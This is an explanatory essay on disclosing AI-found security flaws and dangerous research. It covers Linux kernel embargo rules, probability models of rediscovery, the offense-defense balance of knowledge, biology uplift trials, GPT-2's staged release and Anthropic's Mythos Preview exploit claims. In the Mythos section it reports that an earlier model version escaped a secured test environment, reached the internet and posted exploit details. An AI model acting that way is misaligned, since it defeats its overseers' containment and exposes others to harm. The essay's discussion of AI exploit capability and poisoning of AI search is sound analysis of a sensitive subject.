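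Participants disagreed about whether AI companies might also leak secrets. Kroah-Hartman claimed that modern language models feed their output back into training, which would make anything a researcher typed effectively public. Greg Dahlman pointed out that embargoes on the lists in question last at most 14 days. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* explained, in its account of his argument, that training a model takes far longer, so an embargoed flaw is unlikely to reach other users that way. Dahlman seems right about the timing, but duplicate reports don't require a leak, because two people who ask similar models about the same code can get the same answer independently.

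Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, doubted that attackers need the best models. He argued that a determined person could run a small model several times and help it investigate further, and that larger models mainly save time. He later wrote that he had asked a model on his own computer to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and it found a recently published flaw without a hint. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, companies won't prevent much of this rediscovery by restricting their strongest models.

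### The kernel's rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into the kernel, proposed on 6 May that security bugs found by AI should be public as a rule. Tarreau (2026) quoted and answered him in *Documentation*, a discussion on the kernel mailing list. Torvalds limited his claim to "more or less standard AI tools" and excluded special hardware and nation-state efforts. A flaw that only a restricted model such as Mythos Preview can find might therefore stay secret longer. Tarreau thought the claim "only 99.9% true" and wanted an exception for cases where a reporter might have guided the model with unusual skill or been lucky. But he admitted that most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional, and that the list had just received up to three reports of one issue within two days.

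Later that month Torvalds called AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" and pointed developers to new rules that Tarreau had drafted. *Security bugs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, even if they have "valid reasons to believe it is not". The published version dropped Tarreau's exception. The kernel's security team justified the rule by saying that, in its experience, several researchers find the same bugs, "often on the same day".

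The private list remained for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users, and give an attacker a power they should not have on a correctly configured system. Anyone unsure whether a bug qualified was told to report it privately. The developers may agree to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only so that companies can test it and prepare a large rollout. An older edition of the Linux kernel documentation already set a default of about seven days from report to disclosure.

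Even for AI-found bugs, the rules forbid reporters from posting a reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the bug. Reporters may mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. The developers also promise not to release a working exploit without the reporter's consent unless it is already public. Torvalds's slogan is therefore easy to misread, because the kernel developers decided to discuss the existence of these bugs in public while keeping the means of exploiting them private.

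### Objections from other developers

Joshua Peisach objected that a bug anyone could find is different from one that people know about. Announcing it brings it to many more people, including some who would never have searched. This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Tarreau replied that duplicate reports were now arriving about once a day, and that a flaw found by one model is likely to be found again, perhaps by someone who is already exploiting it. His evidence makes it plausible that some attackers know about a given bug, but it doesn't show that every other attacker would have found it too.

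ROI AI, a company that sided with people who report flaws, called reporting them publicly "absurd". It argued that public reports help attackers and rush volunteers, who could work at their own pace if the reports were private. Bachmeyer answered that a maintainer never knows who else has used the same tool and kept quiet about the results. He concluded that if an embargo causes delay, it is prudent to refuse it and finish the patch in public.

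Bachmeyer's condition matters because a small project with one maintainer may not fix a bug any faster when strangers can read about it. Dahlman similarly argued that AI had reduced the work of finding flaws much more than the work of fixing them, and that shorter embargoes would not close this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* supports him on the workload. Developers had fixed roughly 500 catalogued flaws per release through much of the previous series of versions, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Many of the new findings were minor bugs in obscure drivers, and some were false reports from AI tools. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote that his team was "completely overwhelmed".

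Schneier's 2007 argument fits this situation poorly. He wanted publication to put pressure on companies that preferred not to fix their products. The kernel's maintainers were willing to fix theirs but short of time, so they needed help more than pressure. Publication can also bring help if people who report bugs send patches too, as Torvalds urged.

### How often someone overtakes an embargo

A simple model shows how much rediscovery matters. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of r per day, so that the average wait until someone finds it is 1/r days. The chance that nobody finds it during an embargo of T days is e^(−rT), and the chance that somebody does is

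1 − e^(−rT).

If the average wait is a year, r is 1/365, and a 90-day embargo gives 1 − e^(−90/365), or about 22%. If the average wait is ten days, a seven-day embargo gives 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

| Average wait until someone else finds the flaw | 7-day embargo | 14-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| 100 days | 7% | 13% | 59% |
| 10 days | 50% | 75% | over 99% |

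If the average wait fell to ten days, developers who had accepted a 22% risk with a 90-day embargo would have to cut the embargo to about two and a half days to keep the same risk, which few could manage. Openwall, which runs a private list where Linux distributors prepare fixes together, recorded embargoes of nearly 12 days for one flaw in February 2026 and just over 14 days for a group of flaws in March.

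Ten days is an illustration, and the true average may well be longer. Tarreau counted about one duplicate a day in early May. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, as in March, there was one duplicate for every four to nine distinct bugs. Assuming that duplicates arrive within about a week of the first report, this implies an average wait of roughly 24 to 60 days before someone else reports the same bug. That would happen before a seven-day embargo ended in 11% to 25% of cases, and before a 90-day embargo ended in at least three quarters. This crude estimate misses everyone who found a bug and told nobody, but it suggests that the case against 90-day embargoes is considerably stronger than the case against any embargo at all.

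The rate also varies between flaws and over time. Copy Fail 2, a serious kernel bug of 2026, came from faulty code that dated from January 2017, while other bugs were reported three times in two days. When a company releases a better model, many people may find the same old flaw in the same week.

Most people who rediscover a flaw may also be harmless. If the average wait for any rediscovery is ten days, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw during a seven-day embargo is 50% if everyone who rediscovers it is an attacker, but about 7% if only one in ten is. Nobody knows the real share, because attackers don't send reports to the kernel's security list. Developers therefore have good reason to shorten embargoes, but abandoning them is justified only if Bachmeyer's condition, that secrecy delays the fix, also holds.

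### Public fixes and private exploits

An embargo can also fail because the fix leaks. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux systems, and the developers agreed to keep it secret until 12 May. On 7 May a developer called Trevor, who didn't know about the embargo, published a closely related flaw he had spotted by reading a public change to the code. He told iTnews that he had used no AI. Kim then disclosed Dirty Frag before all the patches were ready. Until they were, administrators could protect their systems by switching off parts of the kernel, but this disabled a common method of encrypting network traffic.

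In November 2026 Torvalds merged a rewrite of the kernel's security guide that accepts some public exposure of AI-found bugs. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) reported that the reporter posts the fix and a description publicly but leaves out how to exploit the bug. The full report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public patch. An earlier version was inconsistent about whether the report itself should go to a public list or only to maintainers. It's FOSS's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* explained that public fixes benefit the kernel because automated tests and reviewers examine them before anyone merges them, whereas fixes sent privately skip those checks.

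Some flaws still go through private channels. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* reported that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had sent reports of several unpatched flaws to the public list, apparently by mistake. Kroah-Hartman replied to each message to ask why it was there. The developers had received a report of one of these flaws from another source a week earlier.

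The calculation is not a reason to publish exploits. Someone who rediscovers a bug still has to work out how to use it, and many attackers lack the skill or patience. Tarreau argued that unskilled attackers who run other people's code do the most damage, and that withholding reproducers slows them down. He thought professional criminals had probably been using some of these bugs for weeks or months. A public exploit would help beginners far more than it would help these professionals.

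How long that protection lasts depends on how hard it is to work out an exploit from the fix. Kaufman's small test suggested that AI models recognise a security patch less reliably when they see only the altered lines, so a terse description may give users some time to update. But Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, which distributes Linux to millions of users, complained that when kernel developers strip out security details, distributors miss important fixes among thousands of routine changes. Demi Marie Obenour replied that the developers expect everyone simply to install the next release, and that even waiting for a release is now too slow. She would prefer the Xen Project's policy of warning selected distributors and cloud companies before publishing a flaw, but acknowledged that the kernel would probably need more staff to run it.

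## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Linux kernel developers can discuss bugs in public because they can usually fix them within days. Biologists and AI researchers often can't count on a fix, so the openness that protects Linux users might do harm in their fields. Shevlane and Dafoe tried to work out which kinds of knowledge are safer in public in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to knowledge by comparing how much publishing it would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help people who want to prevent it.

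Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a quarrel about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a phrase from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when security researchers often wait only about one. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate relied too heavily on comparisons with computer security.

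### What attackers gain

Publication helps attackers little if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". For example, a gang with good programmers may find a flaw and sell the details to hundreds of people who could not have found it themselves.

Researchers also often say that a rival team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish because the other nine probably will, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper comes out tomorrow, because waiting would protect almost nobody.

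To benefit from a publication, attackers also have to notice it, understand it, and have the money, equipment and any further knowledge needed to use it. Some defensive research helps attackers too. If a company publishes a program that detects AI-written text, a propagandist can run drafts through it until one passes.

Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes very capable attackers. Publishing working exploit code extends it to "script kiddies", who run attack programs that other people wrote. So in AI, a new idea is most useful to strong programmers who hadn't thought of it, code is more useful to weaker ones, and model weights are most useful to people who can't afford to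 train the model.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already know what a publication reveals. A warning is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but it can be valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters. Publication may also lead more people to look for a solution.

Defenders' effort is wasted unless a solution exists. Sometimes a small change removes the weakness, or defenders can detect an attack early enough to stop it. But knowing how to attack doesn't always help anyone defend. Shevlane and Dafoe use the example of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, when a centrifuge design would have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb but not a better bunker.

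Defenders then have to spread the solution. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor, but owners of physical locks have to replace them one building at a time. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he was following the customs of his profession.

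Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, not the other benefits of publishing research, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. A paper that makes misuse somewhat more likely might therefore still be worth publishing. They also recommend judging a line of research as a whole. GPT-2's text was hard to steer towards a chosen topic, which led some people to consider the model harmless, but later models had already begun to overcome this limitation.

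### Why software's habits may not suit AI research

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publication helps them less.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. Some researchers proposed warning the public about fake text, but people who take the warning seriously might also start to distrust true information.

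A model that generates fake text can also help defenders recognise it, but attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them. Detecting fake voices might mean monitoring private calls and flagging some real voices as fake.

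The effect of publication also depends on who would have made the discovery anyway. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could make it, but many smaller groups do not. Defenders include companies such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and would probably have had the same insight. In such a case, publication helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

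In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue from examples, mostly of fake text and voices, rather than from measurements. By 2026, one of the main worries was that models could find software flaws. Their case for telling the people who can patch a flaw still applies when a model finds it. Their doubts about publication apply more strongly to the model itself, since patching one flaw doesn't stop the model from finding others.

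Later writers have been more confident in the lessons of software. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, quotes the view that cybersecurity history shows we can benefit from open-source tools with both good and bad uses. *AVISE* (2026), which introduces a framework for testing the security of AI systems, goes further, warning that if researchers stopped publishing testing tools, only malicious people would have sophisticated ones. This assumes that attackers would get equally good tools without the researchers' help, which is plausible for professional criminals but less so for beginners. *AVISE* still recommends that people who find flaws with its tools report them privately first.

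### A rule for deciding whether to publish

A simple rule makes these disagreements easier to locate. It is an illustration and doesn't appear in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. Publish if

q × b > (1 − p) × h.

Here p is the chance that attackers already have the knowledge or soon will, h is the harm if they newly gain it, q is the chance that defenders act on the publication, and b is the harm averted if they do. The left side is the expected benefit of publishing, and the right side is the expected cost.

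Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a popular browser. Other people are probably using similar tools on the same code, so p is 0.8. The browser's maker has a good security team, so q is 0.7. If b and h are both 10 on the same scale of harm, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so publishing is better than saying nothing.

Now suppose a biologist discovers a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Few attackers could have found it, so p is 0.2. No vaccine is expected soon, so q is 0.1. With b and h still at 10, the expected benefit is 1 and the expected harm is 8, so the biologist should keep quiet.

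| | p | q | b | h | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Pathogen method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

These numbers are invented, but neither verdict depends on their exact values. With the other inputs unchanged, publishing the browser flaw remains better than silence unless p falls below 0.3. The biologist should publish only if p is above 0.9 or q is above 0.8. A real pathogen could do far more damage than a browser flaw. Multiplying both b and h by a thousand would not change the verdict, but it would make a mistake a thousand times worse.

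The rule compares publication only with silence, but there are usually other options. If the researcher reports the browser flaw privately and the maker is just as likely to fix it, users get the same expected benefit of 7 and attackers learn nothing from the report. Private reporting then beats publication, even though publication beats silence. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to compare all the available ways of disclosing something. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, published measurements of what AI models could do but privately disclosed the real flaws in its nonpublic collection.

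### Which inputs people dispute

Torvalds and Tarreau think p is close to 1 for kernel bugs found with ordinary AI tools. But a single value of p doesn't distinguish professional criminals, who may already have an exploit, from beginners, to whom it would be new. A biologist who is sure that another group will publish a dangerous method could also set p at 0.95 to justify publishing it, which is the reasoning Shevlane and Dafoe want to prevent.

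Sceptics about biological risk argue that h is small. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay against restricting open-source models, points out that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is access to refined uranium, which governments can control without censoring physics textbooks. If access to materials similarly accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a bioweapon, a model that supplies knowledge can remove at most the other 0.1%. h would then be tiny, but b would shrink too, because there would be fewer attacks to prevent. The percentages are hypothetical, and the argument fails if an attacker has the materials and lacks only the knowledge.

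Defenders may read a publication and still do nothing, which lowers q. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) reports that work on attacking AI systems is often more plentiful and better rewarded than work on defending them. It adds that the bottleneck may be engineering, deployment and maintenance, which more papers wouldn't fix. The overwhelmed kernel maintainers face this bottleneck. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes faster patching and tools that favour defenders among its priorities, and progress on either would raise q for software.

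Finally, b should include only the harm that defenders avert because of the publication. This is easy to forget because the people estimating b often want to publish. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can plant material online so that AI search tools cite it. The researchers justify publishing partly on the grounds that companies already sell this service, which amounts to a high p. They also expect their measurements to help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the know-how, and argue that without the measurements nobody could judge how serious the problem is. They are withholding the templates for generating such content. Their case seems reasonable, though it would be stronger if they named a search company that planned to use the results.

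### How long defence takes

An attacker can use published knowledge until defenders have a remedy in place, and the length of that wait differs enormously between fields.

| Field | Main defence | Time needed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A patch | Days or weeks | The developer, then users or their automatic updates |
| Biology | A vaccine | Months or years, if one is possible | Scientists, regulators, manufacturers, health services and the public |
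| Persuasion | No clear fix | Unknown | Nearly everyone who relies on voices, messages or news |

Even a fast patch leaves people exposed while it spreads. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a race. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. In each round the attacker's exploit does damage equal to

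d × (1 − c),

where d is the damage when nobody has the patch and c is the share of users who do.

Suppose that another 10% of all users install a patch each week and that an exploit appears on the day the patch ships. The damage is d in the first week, 0.9d in the second and so on, for a total of 5.5d. If the patch had arrived 50 weeks later and then spread at the same rate, the total would be 55.5d, about ten times as much. A vaccine that takes a year to arrive has roughly this disadvantage compared with a prompt patch. The difference would probably be larger for a contagious disease, because the damage grows from week to week.

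Landolt and colleagues argue that AI is eroding the head start that coordinated disclosure gives defenders, partly through rediscovery of the same flaws and partly because the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. In their model, giving both sides the same improved AI doesn't help the defender and can make things worse, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, but giving it to the defender first does help. The model can't show how large that advantage would be in practice, because its estimates of each side's abilities came from a panel of language models. But it suggests that even in software, where defence is fastest, who gets the knowledge first matters a great deal.

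Publication sometimes helps defenders in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and by December health services were giving people vaccines that had passed large trials. The virus was already spreading, so attackers had little to gain from the genome, while vaccine developers could do a great deal with it. In terms of the rule, p was close to 1. The opposite is true when a scientist invents a new pathogen. Vaccines may also be unachievable for some viruses. Shevlane and Dafoe point to HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of work.

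Persuasion is the hardest of the three to assess because defenders don't agree on what a remedy would look like. A company can guard against a fake executive by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money, but no similar rule would protect a voter who reads a hundred persuasive messages from people who don't exist. Platforms can delete fake accounts centrally, which is faster than teaching every user to spot them, but they have to detect the accounts first. Someone who publishes a new method of AI persuasion therefore can't assume that q is high just because many people will read the warning. But a single successful message usually does much less damage than a pathogen, so h may also be lower.

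### What trials in biology have measured

For biology, researchers have begun to measure one part of h, the "uplift" that AI gives people who lack training. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with an AI system than without it. The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled parts of the work of producing a virus but used safe stand-ins. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

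Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. A difference this small could easily be chance. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

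So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the result is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

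The trial also shows how hard it is to use published knowledge. The internet group could read textbooks and watch videos, and the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, yet 71 of 76 people didn't complete the sequence. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Shevlane and Dafoe would call this a lack of "absorption and application capacity". The result supports the sceptics' view that facts alone don't help a novice very much, but the trial didn't test how hard it would be to get the materials, because the participants already had them.

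AI helped novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four comparable sets of problems. The study had only 57 participants. It used models from the same generation as the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain the difference. Professional scientists seem to see a similar difference. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall described a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less in the laboratory.

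### Why the 2025 result says little about 2026 models

Participants in the laboratory trial mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models had overtaken by the time the results came out in February 2026. In a personal post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team noted that four new leading models launched during the trial. He still thought the result was informative because it surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

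A later analysis suggests that the models' mistakes partly explain the low success rate. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and notes with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They reported that the models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions, so Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find more uplift. However, they compared the models' advice, and better advice may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

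Other work suggests this gap hasn't closed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a laboratory had at each of 20 real decision points and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The models often interpreted earlier experiments well but chose the wrong next one. This is a small test by a company that works in the area. Open-ended research is also harder than following a known procedure, so a low score doesn't show that the models would fail to help a novice follow one.

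Newer trials with human participants have mostly assessed written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts write attack plans with and without a model. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

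Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial of planning for a biological attack. The company compared its new model with Kimi K3, which anyone can already download, to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk its own release would add. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. As of November 2026, no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have reported results.

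Novices may also be the wrong group to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The METR post calls for trials with teams of experts, which are harder to recruit and score, and proposes a new set of trials about every six months. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, but finding people who could run it was the greater difficulty, since it took a team of four over a year. Even trials every six months would suit only releases that a company can reverse, which rules out open weights.

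## Announcing a dangerous capability while withholding the model

A laboratory can announce that its model is dangerous while letting few or no outsiders test it. Readers then have to rely on the laboratory's account, and the laboratory has a commercial interest in what they conclude. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders have since checked much of Anthropic's account, but not all of it.

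### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse. Some AI researchers considered this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions over several months. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told the US Congress in June that this was a prototype for responsible norms.

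Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, took the opposite course. In September 2019 he and four colleagues published CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still holding back. They put the trained weights online straight away, arguing that openness and replicability are central to science and that the default should therefore be to release complete results. They accepted that people could misuse the model, and asked users not to promote violence or hate with it. Socher therefore expected anyone withholding a model to justify it, whereas OpenAI thought uncertainty about misuse was reason enough to wait.

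OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, and the harms it had feared did not materialise. The Decoder suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. The outcome is some evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, but little evidence about whether the delay helped. By November anyone could download CTRL, a comparable text generator, so the last two months of waiting probably protected almost nobody. We also don't know how many fake reviews people wrote with GPT-2, since they had no reason to disclose it.

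Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. For several years companies mostly ignored that precedent and released their models after testing them and adding safeguards.

Readers in 2019 could tell that GPT-2 wrote fluently, but not whether its text would deceive many voters or customers. Claims about hacking are easier to check because, if a model has found a real flaw in a program, the program's developers can reproduce it.

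### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let an attacker without a password take full control of certain file servers. Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote the exploit for it without human help.

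Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack people using Firefox. But both models faced the same test, so their results are still comparable. In another test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 of none.

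Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This is an anecdote about people at an AI company, and nobody has reported a controlled trial. They also reported that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

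Anthropic also published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. It described some embarrassing incidents, including one in which an earlier version of the model escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

### Sealed evidence for unpublished flaws

Carlini and colleagues recognised that withholding the details of unpatched flaws made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published a cryptographic hash for each unpublished flaw or exploit they discussed.

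A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work out the document from the string or write a second document that gives the same string. Anthropic published the strings in April and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then run the document through the function, and a matching string shows that Anthropic had that exact document in April.

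Until Anthropic publishes the report, the string proves very little. Carlini and colleagues admit that the file behind it could be empty. Even after publication, the string shows only that the report existed on a certain date. It can't show whether a model wrote the report without help, or how many worthless reports the same search produced.

Anthropic has since extended the practice. By 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a hash and a date. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only after the disclosure period ends. The FreeBSD flaw and dozens of others now have public identifiers, so outsiders can look them up in the affected projects' records.

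### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to the model for eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and for over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

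The company expected other developers to build similar models before long, and some of them might release theirs carelessly. If the makers of important software could use Mythos Preview first, they could find and fix many flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Carlini and colleagues compared language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Attackers used fuzzers when they first appeared, but today fuzzers mainly help defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to mainly help defenders eventually, although attackers might gain more at first if laboratories release the models carelessly.

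This plan works only if defenders use the time to install fixes. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's dashboard for its own findings in open-source software (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%.

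That percentage understates what the head start achieved, because it leaves out flaws that partners fixed in their own products and because some of the reports were only days old. It also includes findings by other Claude models. Even so, if attackers got an equivalent model today, about seven in eight of the reported flaws might still be there to find. Anthropic wrote in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

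### Small models and the showcased flaws

The security company AISLE soon questioned whether finding these flaws required a restricted model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them with open weights. All eight models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments models read and write. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 for the same amount of input to Mythos Preview.

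The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how very large numbers overflow. One small open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and proposed essentially the right fix. Another, Qwen3 32B, had done well on FreeBSD but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Fort described this pattern as a "jagged frontier" and concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE builds and operates such systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Fort published the full transcripts.

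Anthropic's model started with whole programs, while Fort's models each received one function that he already knew to be faulty. They also got background information, such as which values came from the network, and sometimes hints about what to consider. Fort acknowledges these differences and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, though he adds that a good system would narrow down the code in a similar way.

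Choosing vulnerable code beforehand also meant that the test couldn't measure false alarms. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored eight out of eight. After Fort published his results, a reader, Chase Brower, tried the smallest model on the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested the repaired code himself, mostly three times per model. GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe every time, but three of the other models called it vulnerable every time. Across all models, 13 of the 19 runs gave a false alarm.

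To see why this matters, suppose that a program has N functions, of which n have a serious flaw. A model detects a share s of the real flaws and wrongly flags a share f of the safe functions. The share of its warnings that are real is then

sn / (sn + f(N − n)).

With 10,000 functions, ten real flaws and a model that never misses one, the result depends almost entirely on f.

| Safe functions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real flaws found | Share of warnings that are real |
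|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

In a test with only faulty functions, every warning is real, no matter how high the false-alarm rate is. The repaired FreeBSD function was an unusually hard case because it looks almost exactly like the faulty one, and the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. But even a false-alarm rate of 1% would give developers ten false reports for every real one.

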